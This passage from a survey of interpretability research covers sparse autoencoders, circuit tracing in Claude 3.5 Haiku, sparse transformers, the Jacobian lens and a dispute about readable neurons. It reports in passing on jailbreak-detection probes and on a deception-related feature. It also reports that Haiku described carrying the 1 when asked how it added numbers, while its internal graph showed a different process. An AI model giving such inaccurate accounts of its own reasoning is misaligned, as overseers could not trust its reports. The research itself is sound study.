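In their example, four topics are equally common, each has its own next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one topic, the model gets that topic right but has to guess among three words for the others, so its average error is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two topics, the model always has to guess between two words, and its average error is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Superposition remained the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons,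 although in autumn 2026 some researchers disputed how much neurons mix concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If concepts correspond to overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without knowing the concepts in advance. Many adopted the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe a version with these steps:

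1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and save the vector x that one layer produces at each token.
2. Calculate an activation for each feature, fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ), where wᵢ is a list of trained weights and bᵢ a constant. There are usually many more features than entries in x.
3. Rebuild the vector by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation: x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.
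4. Adjust the weights, constants and directions to reduce the loss, averaged over all the saved vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activation, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, prevents the autoencoder from lowering the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long directions.

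In the pentagon, the point (1, 0) is one unit along the first feature's direction. It is also the sum of the two neighbouring directions, each multiplied by 1.62. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the single feature and 3.24λ for the pair, so training pushes towards the single feature.

The penalty also makes activations too small. For a single feature with a true strength of 1 and an activation of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the activation is 0.9. Templeton and colleagues believed this shrinkage did significant harm.

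As with neurons, training does not name the features, so a person or a language model has to look at the texts that activate a feature and describe what they have in common. There is also no correct list of features to check the results against. A higher λ leaves fewer features active at once but makes the reconstruction worse, and Templeton and colleagues said it was not clear how to balance the two.

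### Testing the method on a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues started with a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of many sizes on 8 billion saved vectors and mostly studied one with 4,096 features. Of these features, 168 never fired on any of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

One of the researchers then scored features and neurons without knowing which was which, using texts that activated them weakly as well as strongly. The team considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the scorer could not even guess what a neuron represented. The difference is large, but the sample contained only 162 features and neurons, and the scorer belonged to the team.

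The researchers examined a few features in more detail, including one for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activated this feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No neuron responded as specifically to Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of languages other than English. When the researchers removed the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model had been using it.

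A second transformer, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, had a very similar feature, and the two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91. The researchers also shuffled the first transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the activations that resulted. Many of the autoencoder's features fired on a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. The richer features must therefore reflect what the transformer had learned as well as patterns in the text.

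To estimate how much of the layer the features covered, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. This increased the model's prediction error 21% as much as removing the layer did. An autoencoder with 131,072 features reduced that to 5.5%. They called coverage the question they were "least able to answer", because they expected each further improvement to require more and more features, and not all the features had a clear meaning.

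### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported extending the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the network.

| Number of features | Share that never fired in 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2 |
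| 33.6 million | 65% | 11 |

The largest autoencoder therefore had only about 12 million working features. The last column shows feature splitting, in which a larger autoencoder divides one general feature into several narrower ones. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and each autoencoder accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the vectors.

Many features were more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another responded to bugs in three programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in ordinary English.

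To test whether features affected the output, the researchers held one at an artificial value while Claude generated text. Claude wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge when the bridge feature was held at ten times its usual maximum. It produced an error message for correct code when the bug feature was at three times its maximum. When a feature for addition was at five times its maximum, it gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

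Activations this high do not occur in normal use, so these results show effects a feature can have, but not necessarily its usual ones. Other tests used normal activations. In one, the model had to complete "John feels" after a quote in which John said he wanted to be alone. The researchers switched off the active features one at a time and measured how much each change reduced the lead of "sad" over "happy" as the next word. The largest reductions came from switching off a feature for wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

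The researchers acknowledged that their autoencoders missed many concepts. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Common concepts were much more likely to have their own features. The researchers estimated that an autoencoder would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A combination of other features can still represent a concept that lacks its own. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

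"Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024) called it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features in the layer it studied. Finding every feature in every layer with the same method would take much more computation than training Claude took.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

A feature can have a clear meaning and still be less useful than a direction that takes less computation to find. In a small comparison, though, Templeton and colleagues took the model's activations on a few examples with a concept and subtracted its activations on a few without it. The resulting directions usually failed to steer Claude as intended, even where features succeeded. The team said that this was not a rigorous test against other steering methods.

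*AxBench* (2025) introduced a benchmark for steering and reported in its subtitle that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Jørgensen and Hansen partly disputed this in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026). They used a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, and found that sparse autoencoders then did nearly as well on the same benchmark as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small number of extra weights. The poor results in 2025 may therefore have come partly from choosing the wrong features or mislabelling them. But a method that needs supervision to find the right feature loses some of its advantage over methods that train directly on labelled examples.

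Nanda's team at Google DeepMind chose a practical test, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the team's 2025 report, describes how the team trained probes to recognise harmful prompts that used various jailbreaks, then tested the probes on jailbreaks absent from the training data. The team had expected a probe that used only a few readable features to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

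Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which use the model's whole internal vector and performed almost perfectly. The team called the probes "really good and cheap" and gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

One possible explanation for the result is that a linear probe trains on labeled examples of harmful intent, whereas a sparse autoencoder trains without labels and may not have a feature that matches the concept. Another is that some of the relevant information is in the part of the vector that the autoencoder does not reconstruct.

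*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar results for probing in general. Autoencoders occasionally beat the baselines on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. They also seemed promising for finding accidental correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results with simpler methods.

### Different features from the same model

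In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested the assumption that a model has one true set of features for an autoencoder to find. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. If both autoencoders in a pair had found the model's real features, their feature sets should have been nearly the same.

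They paired the features of the two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize the average similarity, first using the weights that detect each feature and then using the directions that rebuild the vector. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings and the angle between the two was about 45° or less each time. This is a fairly generous standard, since two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart.

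For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the 131,000 features were shared, compared with 42% of 33,000 for Pythia, a much smaller model. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Features without a counterpart were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An autoencoder's random starting weights can therefore cause it to miss a feature with a clear meaning.

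Most of these autoencoders kept a fixed number of the strongest features at each token instead of using the sparsity penalty. Autoencoders trained with the penalty had more features in common, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, but larger autoencoders overlapped less, which is a problem for anyone hoping to find all the features by making the autoencoder larger. Bricken and colleagues had found matching features in two separately trained transformers, but these features responded to conspicuous kinds of text, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences.

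Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model uses. They also cited research suggesting that some concepts do not correspond to single directions. If so, different autoencoders may approximate the same concept with different sets of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) returned to the problem, and its subtitle includes the warning that "functional behavior does not guarantee feature reproducibility".

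Researchers can't check an autoencoder against the true features of Claude or Llama, because nobody knows what those are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead used artificial data created from features the researchers had chosen. Three of the four leading designs they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though these designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. The figure of at least 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore weak evidence that its autoencoders found the right features. It also leaves up to 35% of the variation unexplained. Other tests give stronger evidence for individual features, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

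### Finding concepts that nobody was looking for

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that most of these setbacks concern acting on known concepts, such as detecting harmful intent or steering a model towards a chosen subject. They accept that sparse autoencoders may be worse than other methods at these tasks. But they think autoencoders are especially good at discovering concepts that researchers had not thought of, whereas a probe can only look for concepts someone has already defined.

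Researchers using a probe must choose in advance what to look for, and they can choose wrongly. Templeton and colleagues recount a dispute over a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Researchers had looked for a record of where the black and white pieces were, but the model recorded which pieces belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. Templeton and colleagues point out that researchers using an autoencoder would not have had to start from the wrong assumption. In their own work on Claude, a feature for internal conflict became active in an example of deception, and they said they might not have thought to look for it.

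Autoencoders can still miss features that a model has. Templeton and colleagues also cite a study of an Othello model in which autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of the board. This matters most for the ambition Paulo and Belrose describe of listing all of a model's features to verify that it will never lie. Researchers could investigate a feature for deception if they found one, but failing to find one would not show that the model cannot deceive.

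Even a complete list of features would not explain how a model gets from one to the next. To trace those steps, Anthropic used transcoders, related networks that imitate a feed-forward layer instead of rebuilding a single vector.

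## 2025 to mid-2026: Following how a commercial model produces an answer

People who call language models black boxes usually mean that nobody can say how a model arrived at a particular answer. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method for partly tracing how one of its commercial models does this. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. In its announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company wrote that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

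### From a prompt to a graph

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each active feature contributed to the next word and to other features. This took six steps:

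1. They trained a transcoder, a more readable substitute for Haiku's feed-forward layers in which only a few features are active at once.
2. They ran Haiku on the prompt, recorded its attention weights and the amounts by which layer normalisation rescaled each vector, and held these fixed.
3. Wherever the substitute's output differed from the real layer's, they added the difference back in as an "error node". With these corrections, the substitute gives every possible next word exactly the score that Haiku gives it.
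4. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the score of "Austin".
5. They removed the features and connections that mattered least, labelled the rest from the texts that activated them, and grouped similar ones by hand.
6. They changed the activity of these groups in Haiku itself and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

In Anthropic's version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. If x_l is the residual stream at layer l, the feature activations a_l and the imitated output ŷ_l are

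a_l = f(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = D_1l a_1 + D_2l a_2 + … + D_ll a_l

E and D are matrices of trained weights, and D_kl connects the features of layer k to the output of layer l. The function f replaces values below a threshold with zero. Training brings ŷ_l close to the real output and penalises feature activity, as in a sparse autoencoder. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token.

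Because the second step fixes the attention weights, the contributions add up. A feature s contributes a_s × w_st to a later feature t, where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the combined strength of the direct connections between the two features, including those that run through attention heads. For example, if a "Texas" feature had an activation of 3 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it would contribute 1.5. Elhage and colleagues divided small models into paths in a similar way in 2021, but those models had no feed-forward layers.

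Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, including features, and lowers the share of behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so Anthropic published much simpler diagrams.

The graph for the Dallas prompt contained both explanations. One path went from Dallas to Texas and then, together with features for "capital", to Austin, while another went directly from Dallas to Austin. But the graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Haiku and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku then answered "Sacramento".

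### Adding 36 and 59

In 2020 Brown and colleagues could not tell from GPT-3's scores what procedure it used for arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues later described in some detail a procedure that Haiku used. They traced how it answered the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and recorded how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

Haiku computed the approximate size of the answer and its last digit along separate paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for that pair of digits, which then activated features for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

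The feature for 6 and 9 acts like one entry in a memorised addition table. The researchers explained why the network needs such entries. Before the cut-off, a feature's input is the sum of one part that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. If g(1, 4) is the input for 1 + 4, then

g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its input would then also be positive for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would fire for a sum other than 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum.

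The researchers then suppressed some features in Haiku by setting each to the negative of its normal value. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit was that of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Haiku answered 91. Suppressing the feature for the pair 6 and 9 spread the answers over a range of about five numbers. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but the researchers could not always predict which wrong answer an intervention would produce.

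When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of carrying. This is an example of what Lipton called a post-hoc explanation. The researchers suggested that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process.

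The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. They did not know how Haiku detects that such a text calls for addition.

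The work on addition also showed how easily researchers can mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues, relying only on example texts, first labeled a feature as representing sums ending in 5, when it represented the pair 6 and 9. They corrected the label by testing every two-digit sum, but researchers cannot test every possible input on a topic such as harmful requests.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

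Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Haiku writes one token at a time, so it could write most of a line without planning the ending and choose a rhyme only at the last word. The researchers expected to find that it did this.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines, where features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Haiku wrote any of the second line. The graph for "like" also contained the "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons, so the intended ending had apparently influenced the words leading up to it.

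Tests on Haiku supported this. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line-break token. When they suppressed only "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit".

The researchers also activated Haiku's internal representation of "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", activating "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In another poem, activating "rabbit" produced a line that ended in "hare" instead.

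This is strong evidence that Haiku can choose an ending in advance and write towards it, because the interventions changed whole lines and worked on poems the researchers had not picked for the purpose. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

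### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. They wrote that even in these cases they had found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases show that particular mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

One reason is that the transcoder is an imperfect copy. For Haiku, its average normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. Ameisen and colleagues also tested a smaller, 18-layer research model by replacing all its feed-forward layers with a transcoder, without correcting the errors. The altered model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's 50% of the time. The test excluded words that the original predicted easily, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

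Error nodes make up the difference for any one prompt, but nobody can interpret them. In one example, a user asked for a program that searches for passwords, disguising the request with strange spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how Haiku had recognised the request as harmful.

The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so they show what information a head copied but not why it attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a passage that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph showed only that the earlier "Sally" had raised the score of "Sally". It did not show how the model found the right word to copy, the step that induction heads explain in much smaller models. In another example, Haiku correctly chose 1945 from three possible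 years for the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that features marking the correct option had led to the letter B, but not how Haiku identified that option.

Adding the error nodes guarantees that the substitute's output matches the real model's, but not that the substitute produces it in the same way. To check this, the researchers made the same changes in both. One layer later the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean they pointed in exactly the same direction). The differences grew over the following layers, so long chains in a graph are less reliable than short ones. In July 2025 Anthropic published a method for adding explanations of attention to the graphs, and a small example of a transcoder that reproduces a model's behaviour by a different mechanism.

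### Repeating the work on open models

Outsiders cannot check these results on Haiku, but they can try the method on models whose weights are public. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode collected such attempts on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate attribution graphs. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath wrote the introduction. Participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme had written software for small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and EleutherAI had written its own. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* tested cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, using a task whose circuit earlier work had identified.

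Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, who reviewed the results on Neuronpedia, wrote that the attempts reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible, with some missing pieces and some parts that nobody could interpret. The findings in these small models were often less interesting than Anthropic's findings in Haiku. Several of the people involved had developed the original method, so this is not fully independent confirmation, although the models and some of the software were different.

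The review also questions the account of addition. Other researchers have found that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much like the small network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Attribution graphs of the same task show table entries instead. The reviewers think transcoders can "shatter" arrangements like the helix, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry. Ameisen and colleagues considered the two accounts broadly compatible. The table entries may show how Haiku handles each sum but not the simpler pattern that connects the sums.

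Each graph also covers a single prompt. The reviewers compare it to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but researchers have to compare many graphs to learn how the model adds numbers in general.

Training a transcoder to match a model's predictions more closely doesn't necessarily make it better at explaining the model. Other contributors tried to improve a transcoder for GPT-2 this way. Its predictions did get closer, but its readable features then accounted for slightly less of the computation, and the score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

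### Training a transformer to be readable

In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI tried to avoid the need for a substitute by training transformers in which most weights were zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They used a design similar to GPT-2 and trained it on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

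The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do it with everything else frozen at its average activity. The circuits in the sparse models were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the parts in a circuit severely damaged performance, so the model needed them.

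One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and single entries of a key or value, and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the last position attends to the opening mark.
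3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as its value. It copies a positive number for a double mark or a negative one for a single mark, and this determines which mark the model writes.

This account explains where the attention goes as well as what it copies, and the researchers left nothing out of the circuit.

In another task, the model had to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head compared the average with a threshold for nested lists. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while two among 40 give 0.05. As they predicted, the model closed long nested lists with too few brackets. It also closed a simple list with too many brackets when they put an extra open bracket in a comment.

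Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists. Knowing the mechanism had helped the researchers find an error nobody had been looking for.

The drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They considered it infeasible to train a leading model this way or to explain one fully with this method.

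The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked each one out by hand in about a day. In more complicated circuits, single concepts were still sometimes spread over several nodes that also did other things. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even these small models "remain uninterpreted". *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

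Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer model, with connections that translated each model's internal state into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These early results suggest that the two kinds of model represent some of the same things. The researchers also mentioned the more pessimistic possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

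### Reading the words a model is ready to use

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's internal state into a list of words without a transcoder. Researchers had long done this with the matrix that produces a model's final scores, as Geva and colleagues did with neurons, but that method works badly in earlier layers. The Jacobian lens first converts the state into the form used in the last layer, then applies the matrix.

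To find the right conversion, the researchers calculate how a slight change in the state at one layer would alter the last layer's states at the same position and at every later one. They average these effects over positions and over 1,000 texts, which gives one matrix J for each layer:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

word probabilities = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Here h is the state at the chosen layer, h_final is the state at the last layer, W_U is the matrix that produces the final scores, and norm is the usual normalisation. The highest-ranked words are the ones that the state, on average, makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later in the text. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model could put into words in general, rather than what it is about to write in a particular text.

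The lens gives each word a direction at each layer. Usually only about 25 of these directions are active at a time in the middle layers. "J-space" is the researchers' term for the part of the state that a small number of these directions can reproduce.

In one experiment, the model was given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and answered 8. In the middle layers the lens listed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered 6, the number of legs on an ant.

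On 50 similar two-step questions, such a swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses "spider" to work out the answer. If the swap worked only because the direction for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8", both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

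The lens also supports the earlier finding about rhymes. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, which ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the intervention also changed the word before the rhyme.

Most of the model's internal state lies outside the J-space, which accounts for at most 10% of the variation in any layer. To find out what the rest can do without it, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language a passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence, so it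 must have had information about the language that the swap did not change.

They also removed the ten most active word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely changed scores on multiple-choice questions and judgements of grammar. The model did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Anthropic said the J-space is not involved in most of what a model does, including speaking fluently, recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, so reading only the J-space misses most of how a model produces an ordinary sentence.

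The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The researchers compare the J-space to this workspace because many parts of the model can use what is in it. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. The blog post *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the results do not settle that question.

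The lens has other limits. It can detect only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. In roughly the first third of the network it shows almost nothing readable, and they don't know whether this is because of the model or because the lens fails there. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. The researchers found that the question the model is asked affects which concepts appear in the J-space, but they have not identified the mechanism that puts them there.

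## Autumn 2026: The dispute over readable neurons and how much is understood

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons seemed impossible to read. In November 2025 Transluce, the laboratory that had investigated the 9.11 mistake, reported that these substitutes are sometimes unnecessary. In a conference paper that followed, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from a model's own neurons and found that they were as small as circuits built from autoencoder features. In the autumn of 2026 a much bolder claim about neurons started a public argument over how much of a language model anyone understands.

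### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

The main test was whether a verb agrees with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. The researchers paired each sentence with one in which the number was different, here "The athletes that the managers like". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to choose the neurons for a circuit and 40 more to test it. Each neuron got a score:

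score = Δv × ∂m/∂v

Here Δv is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences, m is the gap between the final scores of the two verbs, and ∂m/∂v is how fast that gap grows as the activation rises. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 in one sentence and 1 in the other, and each extra unit of activation widens the gap by 0.2. The neuron's score is then 2 × 0.2, or 0.4.

Arora and colleagues kept the highest-scoring neurons, held all the others at their average activation and measured how much of the gap survived:

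faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with no circuit) / (gap in the full model − gap with no circuit)

With about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons, the result was close to 1. The reverse test, holding only those neurons at their averages, removed almost the whole gap. Choosing the neurons without paired sentences gave similar results, which is useful because ordinary text doesn't come in pairs.

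Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, partly because they used the entries of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, rather than the neurons' activations. Each entry is a sum over every neuron in the layer, and nothing in the design gives a single entry its own meaning. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The researchers also changed how they calculated ∂m/∂v. The older method averages the effect over several steps between the two activations, and gives noisy results in deep networks. The new method holds the attention weights, the normalisation and part of each neuron's curve fixed, much as Anthropic's attribution graphs do. They used this simplification only to choose neurons, and tested the circuits in the real model.

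A circuit of neurons needs no error nodes, because it is made of the model's own parts. On questions like the one about Dallas and Austin, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that connected a city to its state, and changing the activity of these neurons changed the answer.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple task, though. The faithfulness score also depends on replacing everything outside the circuit with averages, and Miller and colleagues had shown that this choice can change such scores a great deal. A small circuit shows only that a few neurons matter, and those neurons might still be ones that no person can describe.

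### What Cammarata says researchers misread

Nick Cammarata helped persuade the field that neurons were tangled. In 2019 he and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network (not a transformer), and he later started a project at OpenAI that used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons. He now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026 he took back much of the earlier evidence in a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he called a working hypothesis.

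The most famous polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

In another well-known circuit, a neuron for cars seemed to pass its signal to a set of unrelated neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah had taken this as superposition, thinking the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. It was the only such circuit he and Olah published, and he knows of no others.

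Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames design faults that overloaded the later layers and weak tools that made those layers look worse than they were. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary improvements that other researchers had devised to help deep layers learn. He then found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

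He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks store unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have done this most. According to Cammarata, the small versions were as readable as the large ones but used broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars.

This is a good test of the two explanations, although he was judging readability in support of his own hypothesis and the test covers only one image network. Elhage and colleagues' tiny networks did store five features in two dimensions, and the retrained InceptionV1 does not refute that result.

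Cammarata thinks most neurons that still seem to mix concepts started by detecting one thing and extended to related things during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. It uses the gated neurons that Shazeer tested, whose activations can be strongly negative. When its activation is negative, a neuron subtracts its fixed vector from the residual stream, so Cammarata separately counted each neuron's positive and negative sides, which he calls poles. He estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.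 This means a neuron that responds positively to one topic and negatively to an unrelated one counts as two readable poles.

The figures from 2023 were much lower. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, and Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But the models, tools and standards have changed since then, so the figures do not show how much of the difference comes from the neurons themselves.

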